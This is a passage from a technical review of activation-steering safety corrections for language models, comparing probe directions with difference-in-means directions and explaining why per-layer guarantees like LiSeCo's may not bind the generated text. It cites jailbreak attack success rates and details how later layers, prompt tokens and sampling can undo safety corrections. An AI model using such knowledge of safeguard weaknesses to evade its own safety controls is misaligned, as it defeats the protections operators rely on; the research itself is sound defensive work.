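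A flat probe also has less freedom to fit noise. The 2.75 million training activations come from only 320 harmful requests under nine attacks, and activations from the same response are far from independent. BarrierSteer's success on new requests is evidence against serious overfitting, but Chen and colleagues' experiments show that a more flexible classifier can produce worse corrections. They used ordinary neural networks, trained as safety classifiers, in SaP's steering procedure. On Ministral-8B, the network was slightly more accurate than SaP (92.9% against 90.8%), yet attacks succeeded about 41% of the time with the network and 3% with SaP. Training for accuracy directly checks only whether the classifier puts activations on the right side of the boundary, but a correction also depends on the classifier's gradient.

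This suggests trying several flat probes before a neural network, though it doesn't clearly favor flat boundaries, because SaP's boundaries are curved in activation space. An exact quadratic program that requires every probe score to be at or below its target would keep LiSeCo's guarantee for all 14 categories at once. BarrierSteer's linear version does not test this approach, because its constraint also depends on the previous token. A fair comparison of flat and curved barriers would use corrections of similar length and measure refusals and text quality as well as harm.

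## The case that a probe's direction need not change behaviour

With a flat boundary, LiSeCo moves every unsafe activation along the probe's weight vector w, the shortest way to change the probe's score. But the probe is trained without testing how later layers respond to the activation. Those layers may respond mainly to a different direction that is correlated with the probed property in ordinary text. The correction could then bring the score below the threshold and leave the model's behaviour mostly unchanged.

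### Why a probe's weights differ from the difference in means

Suppose that safe and unsafe activations each follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with means μ₀ and μ₁. Both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each entry varies within a class and how the entries vary together. The logarithm of a Gaussian density at x is −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) plus a constant. Subtracting the safe class's value from the unsafe class's gives the log-odds. The terms that are quadratic in x cancel, which leaves

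(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant

This is a probe score with weights w = Σ⁻¹d, where d = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference in means. A logistic probe learns these weights given enough data of this kind.

For example, let activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances 1 and 0.01, and let d = (1, 0.1). The classes are then one standard deviation apart in each entry, so both entries are equally informative. But the probe's weights are (1, 10), because Σ⁻¹ divides each difference by its variance. The second entry gets the larger weight only because its values are smaller.

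To lower the score by 4, LiSeCo's formula gives a correction of about (−0.04, −0.40), which shifts the second entry by nearly four standard deviations and the first by almost none.

The alternative is to measure a correction against the data's own spread, by minimising θᵀΣ⁻¹θ instead of θᵀθ. The solution is then

θ = (c − s) Σw / (w·Σw)

where s is the current score and c the target, as before. Since Σw = d, this correction points along the difference in means. In the example it is (−2, −0.2), two standard deviations in each entry. In ordinary length it is five times as long as LiSeCo's correction (2.01 against 0.40), but measured in standard deviations it is shorter (2.8 against 4.0).

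LiSeCo's correction, applied to the average unsafe activation, moves the second entry to about three standard deviations below the safe average and leaves the first near the unsafe average. Real text rarely produces this combination. The correction along d moves both entries to one standard deviation below the safe average, which is much more typical of real text.

Whether this matters for the text depends on the later layers as well as the geometry. If they respond to the first entry, LiSeCo's correction changes it by 0.04, and the other correction changes it by 2. If they respond to the second entry, LiSeCo's correction changes it twice as much as the other one does.

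LiSeCo's correction also depends on the units of the entries. Suppose, as in the example from Yao and colleagues, an engineer rewrites the model so that the second entry is ten times larger but the output stays the same. Both entries now have a standard deviation of 1, and the probe's weights become (1, 1). LiSeCo's formula then gives (−2, −2), which in the old units is (−2, −0.2), the correction along the difference in means. The two versions of the model produce identical text without correction but could produce different text with it.

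The per-layer guarantee does not depend on this choice. For any direction v with w·v ≠ 0, the correction

θ = (c − s) v / (w·v)

moves the score exactly to c. An engineer can therefore use the probe to decide whether an activation needs correcting and by how much, and then push along d. The quantity w·d is the gap between the two classes' average scores, which is 2 in the example, so lowering the score by 4 takes two steps of length d. All that this version gives up is the shortest Euclidean length.

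### What concept erasure adds

Work on concept erasure leads to the same combination of a probe's weights and the difference in means. Its aim is to remove a property from the activations so completely that no linear probe can find it. Belrose and colleagues introduced the method LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) for this purpose in 2023. Among all affine transformations, which multiply the activation by a matrix and add a vector, LEACE chooses the one that changes activations least, in average squared length, while reducing their covariance with the property's label to zero. For a property that is either present or absent, its solution simplifies to

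x → x − (w·(x − m)) d / (w·d)

where m is the average activation. Here Σ is the covariance of all activations together rather than within each class. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that this leaves the directions unchanged. LEACE therefore measures an activation with the probe's weights and moves it along the difference in means until its score equals the average score.

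LEACE minimises the ordinary length of the correction, as LiSeCo does, but it moves activations along d because its constraint is stricter. It must prevent every linear probe from predicting the class, which requires making the class means equal, whereas LiSeCo only constrains one probe's prediction.

In the two-entry example, with equally common classes, the best probe classifies 76% of activations correctly. If a program moved every activation along w until all of them had the same score, that probe would become useless, but a newly trained one could still classify 69% correctly, because the gap in the first entry would be almost intact. If the program moved them along d instead, no linear probe would beat chance. Similarly, a later layer that reads the property differently from the probe could still detect it after LiSeCo's correction.

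A common steering method removes a concept by subtracting the activation's component along the difference in means. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the LEACE solution when the steering vector has length 1 and the activations are standardised, meaning that they have a mean of zero, a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlation between entries. The probe's weights and the difference in means are then parallel, so there is no dispute about which direction to use.

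Without standardisation, subtracting the component along d still makes the class means equal, but it changes activations more than necessary. In the example, the average squared change is 1.24, compared with 0.76 for LEACE.

Doubling the LEACE step reverses a concept instead of erasing it, so activations for one class come to resemble those for the other. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that this is the smallest affine change that reverses the activations' covariance with the label. This approach assumes that every text belongs to one class or the other. Their MidSteer method doesn't need that assumption, so it can replace one concept with another even if most texts contain neither. In their experiments on language models and image generators, both methods switched concepts more reliably than ordinary steering.

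These methods also change safe activations, which LiSeCo leaves alone. But an engineer can build the methods into the model's weights, so they add no delay. A correction that applies only above a threshold cannot be built into the weights this way, because it is not affine.

### Comparing directions at the same side effect

How much the choice of direction matters in real models is a question for experiments. Earlier comparisons had tested a trained probe against the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole series of directions between them:

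w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

Here I is the identity matrix and Σ is the within-class covariance. In the two-entry example, λ = 0 gives the direction (1, 10), λ = 0.1 gives (1, 1), and a very large λ gives (1, 0.1), the difference in means. For each model and concept, they tried the difference in means itself and 13 values of λ, set as multiples of τ, the average variance per entry.

They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on truthfulness, using TruthfulQA, and on sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. They measured how well each direction predicts a property by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. To steer the model, they added the direction to the activations at one layer a little before the middle of the network. They then measured how much more likely the true answer became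 relative to the best false one, or positive words relative to negative ones.

Moving activations further along a direction usually has a larger effect but also disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions after 200 neutral sentences by the same amount. Otherwise, a direction could appear more effective just because it was applied more strongly.

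Directions near λ = τ predicted the properties best, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The best directions for steering had a λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the difference in means. For every model and property, the range of directions that predicted about equally well did not overlap with the range that steered about equally well. In a repeat of the comparison at ten depths, steering favoured directions closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 cases.

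In these main runs, the texts used to find the directions differed from the steering prompts. In the sentiment test, for example, the directions came from up to 120 words of a review, while the prompt contained only the review's first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test with matching texts. The table gives the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ as a percentage of the effect of the difference in means.

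| Property and model | Different texts | Matching texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% |

The direction that predicts well usually steers worse than the difference in means, often by a large margin. The exception is truthfulness in Gemma with matching texts. The difference in means lost about two thirds of its effect in that case when Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the prompt, so the 130% mostly reflects how weakly the difference in means steered.

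The difference in means is not always the best direction for steering either. With different texts, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference in means did. With matching texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

Much of the pattern fits a simple account in which the language model's behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along d. The probe direction at λ = τ had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with d (parallel directions would have a cosine of 1), so on this account most of a push along the probe direction has no effect on behaviour. Across the directions, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured ones, although the predictions underestimated the effects in Gemma.

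LiSeCo would compare worse at equal probe scores than at equal side effects. For the same drop in score, a push along w is only 25 to 46% as long as a push along d, and only 25 to 46% of that shorter push lies along d. Under the simple model, its effect on behaviour would therefore be 6 to 21% of the effect of the push along d. The correction would be small because the probe is very sensitive to changes along w, and it would change behaviour little because it is small and the later layers mostly don't respond to that direction.

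These numbers may not apply to LiSeCo. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions with a formula instead of training logistic probes, and they had fewer examples than the activations have entries. With so few examples, a logistic probe trained with little regularisation tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which may differ from Σ⁻¹d. LiSeCo's toxicity probes were trained on about 24,000 comments, which is more than the number of entries in the activations. The steering measures are also changes in likelihood, and a true answer can become more likely without becoming the answer the model gives.

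A further test supports the distinction between predicting and steering. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the activations of different models, then used the maps to transfer directions from one model to another. Probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance AUROC. The difference in means kept 44 to 93% of its steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. The 12 cases involve only three models, and part of the loss may come from the maps.

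### Errors that a probe detects but steering does not correct

Even a better direction may not be enough to change behaviour. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B's errors on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The model often answers a question correctly in most of ten attempts but gets it wrong in another long chain of reasoning. Liu calls this overthinking and looked for it in the activations. The knowledge needed to answer correctly is evidently available, since taking the majority answer of ten attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points.

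A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only 4.9 percentage points better than the 66.7% achieved by always guessing "other". Distinguishing overthinking from correct answers was easier, with 81.5% accuracy at the best layer.

Liu then tested 29 ways of adding fixed vectors on the test set of 1,273 questions. The vectors came from differences in means or from probe weights, and the tests varied the layers, strengths and number of directions. None significantly improved accuracy, and the changes ranged from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 12.1. Seven significantly reduced accuracy, judging by the reported p-values and confidence intervals, although Liu summarises the 29 as having about zero effect. The strongest overthinking probe raised accuracy by 1.5 points at a strength of 1.5 and lowered it by 3.8 points at a strength of 3, and only the loss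 was significant.

In the runs for which Liu analysed the full answers, the vectors changed 38 to 56% of them, but the changes did not favour the correct option. As a check on the code, Liu used the same procedure to make the model refuse more requests. With the best setting, refusals rose from 4 to 9 out of 50 borderline prompts.

Liu also removed the component of the activations along the difference in means for overthinking, which reduced accuracy by 3.6 points. Removing random directions had almost no effect on average. The paper's abstract calls this method LEACE, but according to a footnote, the full LEACE transformation remains untested. The drop in accuracy suggests that the direction also carries information the model needs to answer correctly. About 88% of the overthinking vector coincides with a general direction separating right answers from wrong ones, whereas the refusal vector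 barely overlaps with it. Liu suggests checking this overlap before steering, but comparing two properties is not enough to validate the check.

This evidence differs from Sadeghi and Becker's because both the probe weights and the differences in means failed, so replacing one with the other would not have helped. Correctness is also a harder target than toxicity or language because it depends on how the text relates to the question, not just on the text itself. A push towards the average correct answer contains no information about whether the patient has lupus or Lyme disease. Failure to correct medical reasoning is therefore weak evidence that steering will fail to reduce toxicity.

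A separate correctness probe was still useful without steering. Discarding the 40% of answers it rated lowest raised accuracy on the rest to 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points.

### Which findings apply to corrections that depend on the activation

All 29 of Liu's main tests and Sadeghi and Becker's main comparison used fixed vectors, or a push whose length was a fixed fraction of the activation's length. LiSeCo adapts the length of its push to each activation, but at each layer it always pushes along the probe's weights. These findings about which direction changes behaviour are therefore likely to apply to LiSeCo, though those about the damage from pushing indiscriminately may not.

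Sadeghi and Becker provide some evidence that the difference between directions persists. They repeated their test with a method that rotates an activation towards a direction, but less or not at all if the activation already points that way. In the four cases where the rotation was strong enough for a comparison, the best steering directions were again closer to the difference in means than the best predictors were. But for truthfulness, an intermediate direction outperformed the difference in means by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen. For these intermediate directions, the rotation acted more strongly on the task than on neutral text, which probably exaggerates their advantage.

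Sadeghi and Becker also tested using a probe to decide when to steer, then pushing along the difference in means. They asked the models 4,000 factual questions from PopQA and allowed them to answer "I don't know". Steering towards "unknown" raised Llama's abstention rate on its uncertain errors (wrong answers that it seldom repeated when asked again) by 44 percentage points. It also made Llama abstain on 7% of the questions it had answered correctly. Steering only the questions flagged by the probe kept 65% of that increase and reduced abstention on correctly answered questions to 2%.

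For a fair comparison, they also weakened the ungated push until it spoiled the same share of correct answers as the gated version. The gated version still produced more abstentions on uncertain errors: 29% against 25% in Llama, 25% against 12% in Qwen and 17% against 15% in Gemma. Only the Qwen result met the standard they had set in advance. A measure of uncertainty taken from the model's output worked about as well as the probe for deciding when to steer.

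One result of this test favours probe directions. The direction that best predicted "unknown" produced nearly as many abstentions as the difference-in-means direction in Qwen and Gemma, and was clearly weaker only in Llama (32% against 44%).

Liu tested a method closer to LiSeCo on 300 medical questions. At every token, a probe estimated the probability that the answer would be correct, and the program steered the model only if the estimate was low.

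| Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector at every token | −8.0 | 39 | 63 |
| Steering when the probability is below 0.5 | −3.0 | 37 | 46 |
| Steering when it is below 0.3 | +1.3 | 35 | 31 |
| Steering with a scaled push | +2.7 | 45 | 37 |
| Steering along the probe's weights when it is below 0.5 | +0.3 | 38 | 37 |

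Checking the activation first avoided most of the harm, but none of the gated versions improved accuracy significantly. With only 300 questions, the test could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The probe was also a poor guide to when to steer. Liu had trained it on the last token of complete answers, and on intermediate tokens it gave a probability below 0.5 about 93% of the time, so the program steered almost constantly. The paper does not describe a run that calculates the exact push needed to reach a threshold. These results are evidence against a simple form of gating with this probe, but weaker evidence about LiSeCo's rule.

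Liu trained a small neural network to move overthinking activations towards the average correct one, and it was the only method that significantly improved accuracy. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a gain of 2.8 points. The network can vary both the direction and the length of its correction, whereas LiSeCo, with one linear probe per layer, can vary only the length. The network's success suggests that fixed vectors were part of the problem, but it doesn't show that adjusting the length alone would solve it.

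### Evidence that models use what probes detect

Other experiments show that adding a simple vector can change a signal that a model uses. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They computed a vector from the difference between the average activations on 25 questions the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. Adding this vector made the model abstain less often on other questions, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A statistical analysis attributed most of the effect to a shift of confidence between abstaining and the real answers, rather than to a change in how the model acts on its confidence.

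This is good evidence against the broad claim that information in the activations does not influence behaviour. It does not show that a probe's weights would also have changed behaviour, because the vector was a difference in means. Kumaran and colleagues also chose the two groups by how much more confident the model was in its best answer than in abstaining. The vector may therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain, which would make its effect on abstention less surprising.

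Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used difference-in-means vectors to steer summaries written by 13 models. The vectors changed topic, sentiment and readability, but increased toxicity only at strengths that badly damaged the text. Braun et al. suspect that safety training makes the models harder to steer toward toxicity. LiSeCo steers away from toxicity, so this difficulty might not affect it, but the result shows that the same procedure can work for some properties and fail for others.

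The most relevant evidence for probe directions comes from LiSeCo, which switched nearly all of the text to Spanish and beat a fixed difference in means on five of the eight models in the tests by Michaelov and colleagues. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the direction, because LiSeCo also adjusted the length of its corrections and applied them at every layer. The extreme limits it needed are compatible with the sceptics' account, since a long enough correction moves the activation some distance along the difference in means even if it is poorly aimed.

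Cheng and Amo Alonso also reply that, since the activations are certain to satisfy the probes' constraints, the extent to which the text changes as intended tests whether the concept, as the probes represent it, has a causal role in generation. On this view, incomplete control of toxicity is a finding about the model and the probes, and not simply a defect of the method. Michaelov and colleagues argue similarly that a failed language switch is evidence against the probe.

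A success in this test is informative, at least if random pushes of the same length do not have the same effect. A failure is harder to interpret. The model might not use the concept at these layers, or it might use it along a direction in which the correction barely moves the activation, as in the two-entry example. Running LiSeCo again with the same probes and thresholds, but with the correction (c − s)d/(w·d), would help to separate these explanations. Both versions would give the activation exactly the same probe score. If only the push along d changed the text, the problem would be the direction of the original correction. If neither push changed the text, the concept might have no causal role at these layers, or a single linear push might be unable to affect it.

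## Does a constraint on one layer bind the output?

Each corrected activation satisfies its layer's probe, but whether the text also changes depends on how the model processes that activation afterwards. Cheng and Amo Alonso give a condition (Lemma C.1) under which a constraint on one layer would carry over to the output.

### Lemma C.1

Let fₜ(x) be the probe's prediction for an activation x after layer t. Let restₜ stand for all the layers after t, run in order, and let a be the function that scores the output, such as a toxicity classifier. The lemma requires

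fₜ(x) = a(restₜ(x)) for every x

where "every x" means every possible list of numbers of the right length. The two sides are then the same function, so keeping the probe's prediction at or below 0.005 keeps the output's score there too.

Cheng and Amo Alonso call this assumption "rather strict" and say it rarely holds in practice. A probe is trained on a finite set of texts, so training can only show that it is accurate for activations like the ones those texts produce. The lemma also covers activations that no text produces, and a correction may well create such an activation.

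The probe's prediction also stays the same however far an activation moves at right angles to w. For the lemma to hold, no such movement could change the output's score either, even though the remaining layers are highly non-linear.

Another difficulty is that each toxicity probe learned to predict the score of the comment the model had just read, while the lemma concerns the text the model writes next. The two scores are usually correlated, but a prompt that quotes an insult can lead to a calm reply, so the condition can fail even on the training data.

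The lemma's formula also leaves out the unembedding and the choice of tokens, which turn the last layer's activation into the text that the function a takes as input. And it treats the output as a function of one token's activation, although the output also depends, through attention, on the activations of earlier tokens.

In one simple case, a constraint on a single layer does bind the output. Suppose the program corrects the activation after the last layer, and the operator wants "hola" to be more probable than "hello" as the next token. The unembedding matrix has a row of weights u for each token, and "hola" is more probable whenever

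(u_hola − u_hello)·x > 0

This is a half-space whose weights are known exactly instead of learned from examples. Llama, Mistral and Gemma rescale the activation just before this step, but an engineer can adjust the weights to account for that. Toxicity is harder to constrain because it is a property of whole phrases and texts, and no row of the matrix corresponds to it.

### A probe that is right about all the training text

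Suppose activations have two coordinates, which are equal in all training text. The probe score is the first coordinate, and the toxicity of the output depends only on the second. For the activation (2, 2) and a target score of 0, the minimum-norm correction is (−2, 0), which gives (0, 2). This satisfies the probe's constraint but leaves the output as toxic as before, because the second coordinate is unchanged.

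The probe was right about every activation in the training data, but the correction moved the activation to a point where the probe is wrong. Testing the probe on corrected activations would have revealed the problem, but testing it on more ordinary text would not, since the coordinates are equal there too.

If the coordinates were identical, a probe trained by gradient descent from zero weights would weight them equally. Its correction would be (−2, −2), which works. Most of the problem returns if the coordinates differ in noise. If each coordinate is the property plus independent noise, and the noise variance is nine times as large in the second, the best probe has weights proportional to (0.9, 0.1). With exactly these weights, the correction is about (−2.20, −0.24). It lowers the probe score from 2 to 0, but it lowers the second coordinate, which determines the output, only to 1.76.

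*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the same example of two equal coordinates and reports similar redundancy in trained models. Most were small four-layer models that learned formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Jiang deleted the component of the activations along a probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked.

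On the bit-string task and a task about combining permutations, the models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when a single direction was deleted. Jiang then repeatedly trained a probe and deleted its direction, removing 66 to 100 of the 128 dimensions on average. In nine of ten cases, the models lost 78 to 98% of their accuracy above chance, compared with at most 4% for random deletions of the same size. The models relied on the information, but it was present in many directions. On a third task, counting open brackets, deleting one direction removed close to a third of the accuracy.

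LiSeCo also changes activations only along the probe's weight vector, so copies of the property in other directions remain. But with a strict threshold, it moves activations towards the safe side instead of just deleting their component along that vector.

### Later layers can restore the property

LiSeCo measures an activation only after the whole layer has run. While it runs, the layer can use a surviving copy of the property to write the property back along the direction the next probe measures. The next correction removes the property from that direction again, but by then the layer has already used the copy in its other computations.

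Correcting activations before a layer guarantees that they are safe after it only if the layer maps every activation in the first safe half-space into the second. If the layer multiplies activations by a matrix A, and the probes before and after it have weights w₁ and w₂, then the second probe is equivalent to a probe with weights Aᵀw₂ before the layer. Unless Aᵀw₂ is a non-negative multiple of w₁, some activations in the first safe half-space get arbitrarily high scores from the second probe. Aᵀw₂ is very unlikely to be such a multiple if the probes were trained separately.

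Several experiments have measured how much of an edited property returns. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to distinguish paraphrases from passages that the small model Pythia-70M had memorised, such as the opening of the MIT software licence. They tested each probe on a passage left out of its training. At the fourth of six layers, accuracy was 64 percentage points higher than for probes that had to distinguish two sets of paraphrases.

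Removing the probe's direction at that layer cut the difference to 16 points, though the difference partly recovered by the sixth layer. The model still recited the passages, and the typical probability of each token fell by only 5 to 11%. Seven passages in a very small model are limited evidence, but in this test a large change in the probe's reading had almost no effect on the text.

In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) found a more complete recovery in diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling in a row of blanks. They trained probes to estimate how much of the text was filled in, then changed the activations at layer 6 of a 32-layer model to indicate a different stage. By the final layers, the probes' estimates were almost the same as without the change, except for extreme targets such as a finished text. Changes at layer 29 affected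 the model's confidence as expected, while early changes mostly had no more effect than random ones.

This property is unusually easy to restore because the blanks are in the input and any layer can count them again. Toxicity in a prompt could be similarly recoverable, since the toxic words are still in the input.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports nearly perfect reconstruction of a different quantity, a component that arises from interactions in merged models. When this component was erased at depth 3 or 8, later layers rebuilt it before the output, at 99 to 100% of its original size and in almost the same direction. The paper concludes that erasure has to happen late in the network.

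Earlier work found that models can also compensate for disabled parts. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), disabling one attention layer caused another to make up for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in many later layers but described it as imperfect and noisy.

Some of the apparent repair may come from components that always counteract others, rather than from a reaction to the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives this explanation for one well-studied circuit. For example, if one component adds 4 to a score and a second subtracts half of whatever the first adds, the net contribution is 2. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4. Part of an edit's expected effect would disappear under either explanation.

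Small edits may have especially little effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer of six models and measured the change near the end. Rotations had little effect until they passed a certain angle. The models were somewhat more sensitive to directions for single concepts, such as gender, than to mixtures of two. By the fitted formula, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be about 5% larger to have the same effect. This difference matters less for LiSeCo than the size of its correction, which is the smallest that satisfies the probe and may be too small for the later layers to respond.

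In other experiments, edits grew in later layers. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), steering turned the last token's activation by about 12° at the steered layer and by over 40° at the final layer. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that changes in an activation's direction became 24.8 times larger by the final layer, and changes in its length became 7.8 times larger.

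These findings are compatible with recovery, because an activation can end up far from its original position and still have its old probe score. In the merged models, the erased component returned, but the activation as a whole did not return to its original path. So the distance an activation has moved doesn't show whether the intended change survived.

To measure how much later layers restore the property after a LiSeCo correction, a researcher could correct one layer, leave the later ones alone and record their probe scores. Planning corrections across layers could account for some of this recovery in advance. Guaranteeing that the correction persists would require a proof that each layer keeps corrected activations within the next layer's safe half-space, or a way to remove every copy of the information from which a layer could restore the property.

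### The layers after the last correction

Any layer that runs after the last correction can undo it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) added concept vectors to layers 21 to 42 of a model and tested whether the model could detect them. In predictions read from the intermediate layers, the probability of a "yes" answer approached 100% around layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Corrections that stop slightly too early could lose their effect in the same way.

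Cheng and Amo Alonso tested which layers to correct in the English-to-Spanish task. The table gives the average probability that the text is Spanish, followed by the text's perplexity.

| Layers corrected | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.437 / 10.6 | 0.456 / 10.2 | 0.467 / 16.2 |
| Middle only | 0.783 / 9.0 | 0.456 / 11.1 | 0.574 / 8.6 |
| Last only | 0.400 / 8.6 | 0.446 / 10.6 | 0.416 / 7.8 |
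| Before layer 8 | 0.803 / 14.1 | 0.456 / 10.7 | 0.763 / 19.5 |
| Layer 8 onwards | 0.987 / 11.0 | 0.919 / 10.6 | 0.988 / 11.8 |
| All | 0.987 / 21.5 | 0.964 / 10.4 | 0.975 / 41.8 |

Correcting activations from layer 8 onwards worked best overall. Including the earlier layers nearly doubled Llama's perplexity and more than tripled Mistral's, and only Gemma produced more Spanish.

If the lemma's condition held at a layer, correcting that layer alone would be enough. No single layer tested came close, and the best result was 0.783, for Llama's middle layer.

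Single-layer corrections may have been even less effective than they appear from the scores. The ablation has no uncontrolled baseline, and the test set for the language task contained equal numbers of English and Spanish prompts. If the ablation also used prompts in both languages, a model would score about 0.5 without any correction. This would explain why Gemma scored exactly 0.456 in three different settings. The corrections probably did nothing, and about 46 of 100 prompts were already in Spanish. Gemma's score of 0.919 would then correspond to about 0.86 on the English prompts.

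The correction fails at the last layer even though almost nothing remains after it that could restore the property. A more likely explanation is that reaching the probe's boundary there barely changes which tokens are most probable, as when the output depends on the other coordinate. It is unclear whether one more layer runs after this correction, because Cheng and Amo Alonso's formulas leave the final layer's output uncorrected, but their ablation includes what they call the last layer. An engineer can easily make sure that no layer runs after the last correction, but these results suggest that this would not be enough.

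### Earlier tokens keep their activations

LiSeCo corrects only the latest token's activation. When the model starts to write, every prompt token except the last has uncorrected activations at all layers. After each correction, attention can copy information from those earlier tokens into the latest one.

Whether a correction to a generated token persists at later steps depends on the implementation. Most programs store each token's attention keys and values, so a corrected token stays corrected. A program that reprocesses the whole text at each step and corrects only the last position would use uncorrected activations for all earlier positions.

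*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) shows that a probe can read a property from the last token even when the model isn't using that copy of it. Each question required the model to identify the country a city is in and then recall something about that country. From layer 12, a probe could read the country from the last token with 92 to 100% accuracy, but up to layer 20 the model used the copy at the city's own token instead. A correction to the last token in these layers would probably change the probe's prediction without changing the answer.

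Cheng and Amo Alonso observed that LiSeCo works less well when the prompt already has the unwanted property. For example, Gemma needed several tokens to switch from English. They therefore consider LiSeCo better suited to preventing a property than to removing one. Uncorrected prompt tokens are a plausible cause, but models also tend to continue in the language of the prompt because most text stays in one language. However, when Michaelov and colleagues gave their models whole stories in the wrong language, LiSeCo still worked in most cases.

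The toxicity and sentiment tests don't measure this weakness. Cheng and Amo Alonso cut 1,000 texts for each task to their first ten words and kept only the prompts that were not themselves toxic or negative. This leaves out harder cases, such as a user pasting in an abusive message.

Correcting every prompt token as the model processes it would narrow this gap. The probes would need new training data, because LiSeCo's probes were trained only on the last tokens of complete texts. Such corrections could also interfere with legitimate tasks. For example, translating an abusive message accurately requires the information that the correction is meant to suppress.

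### From probabilities to text

In the LiSeCo experiments, the program sampled each token from only the most probable ones, up to a combined probability of 0.3, and penalized tokens already in the text. This penalty takes effect after the last probe, so it can favour a token that the corrected activation made less likely.

Small risks per token add up. If each token had a 0.1% chance of starting a toxic phrase, about 10% of 100-token texts would contain one. That phrase would influence everything after it. Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness, but that token may be unacceptable.

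A text can also change course while an intervention is being applied at every token. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from the task in their prompt. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes returned to the task anyway, and in 3.8% of cases it restarted explicitly with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right". Disabling 26 internal features associated with being on or off topic reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. Such restarts are rare, and the steering method was not LiSeCo.

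Checking the finished text would close this gap and the earlier ones. Cheng and Amo Alonso assume that the operator has access to the scoring function a, so a program could score each text, discard those above the limit and try again. Every text it released would then satisfy the limit, whatever happened inside the model. Retrying would take time, though, and some prompts might never lead to an acceptable text. LiSeCo could still reduce the number of attempts. If it lowered the failure rate from 50% to 10%, the average would fall from 2 attempts to about 1.1.

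### What a bound on the remaining layers would need

Without Lemma C.1, the guarantee at each layer implies nothing about the score of the text. The corrections can still work, as the switch to Spanish shows, because the lemma is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. But how well they work then has to be measured experimentally for each model, property and choice of layers.

A weaker condition would still give a useful guarantee. Suppose someone could prove that

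a(restₜ(x)) ≤ fₜ(x) + ε

for every corrected activation the program can produce. A limit of 0.005 on the probe's prediction would then keep the output's score at or below 0.005 + ε. To estimate ε, researchers would have to run the rest of the model on corrected activations. Natural ones are not enough, since in the two-coordinate example the probe makes no errors on them.

A test covers only a sample, so a proof also needs a limit on how much the result can change between the tested points. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) collects some of the necessary facts. For example, a matrix applied to two activations multiplies the distance between them by at most its norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Layer normalisation, which rescales an activation to a standard size, multiplies the distance by at most 1/s, where s is the smaller of the two activations' standard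 deviations.

These worst-case factors multiply from layer to layer. If each of 20 remaining layers could double the distance, the bound would allow it to grow by a factor of about a million. The 24.8-fold increase suggests that real changes grow far less, but the bound would be too loose to rule anything out.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) avoids this multiplication. It writes the final activation as the original activation at the steered layer, plus the edit, plus what the later layers add. Because each layer normalises its input, the later layers' total contribution has a fixed limit however large the edit is, so a large enough edit must outweigh it. This doesn't help much with a minimum-norm correction. If the correction lowers a score by 4 and the later layers can add anything from −10 to 10, the final score could still be higher than it was without the correction.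 Skifstad and colleagues also prove bounds, but on how closely activations follow a target, not on the text.

Because a half-space is unbounded, the program would also have to keep corrected activations within a bounded region that researchers could test. The proof would have to cover every set of earlier tokens that attention might use. The score can also jump when a single token changes, and tokens are sampled at random, so the most practical goal would be to bound the probability that the text scores above the threshold.

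## What the probe's threshold means, and how calibration limits the guarantee

An operator who sets LiSeCo's threshold at 0.1 would like to conclude that at most one text in ten will be toxic. That follows only if the correction influences the text and a probe score of 0.1 means that about 10% of texts with that score are toxic.

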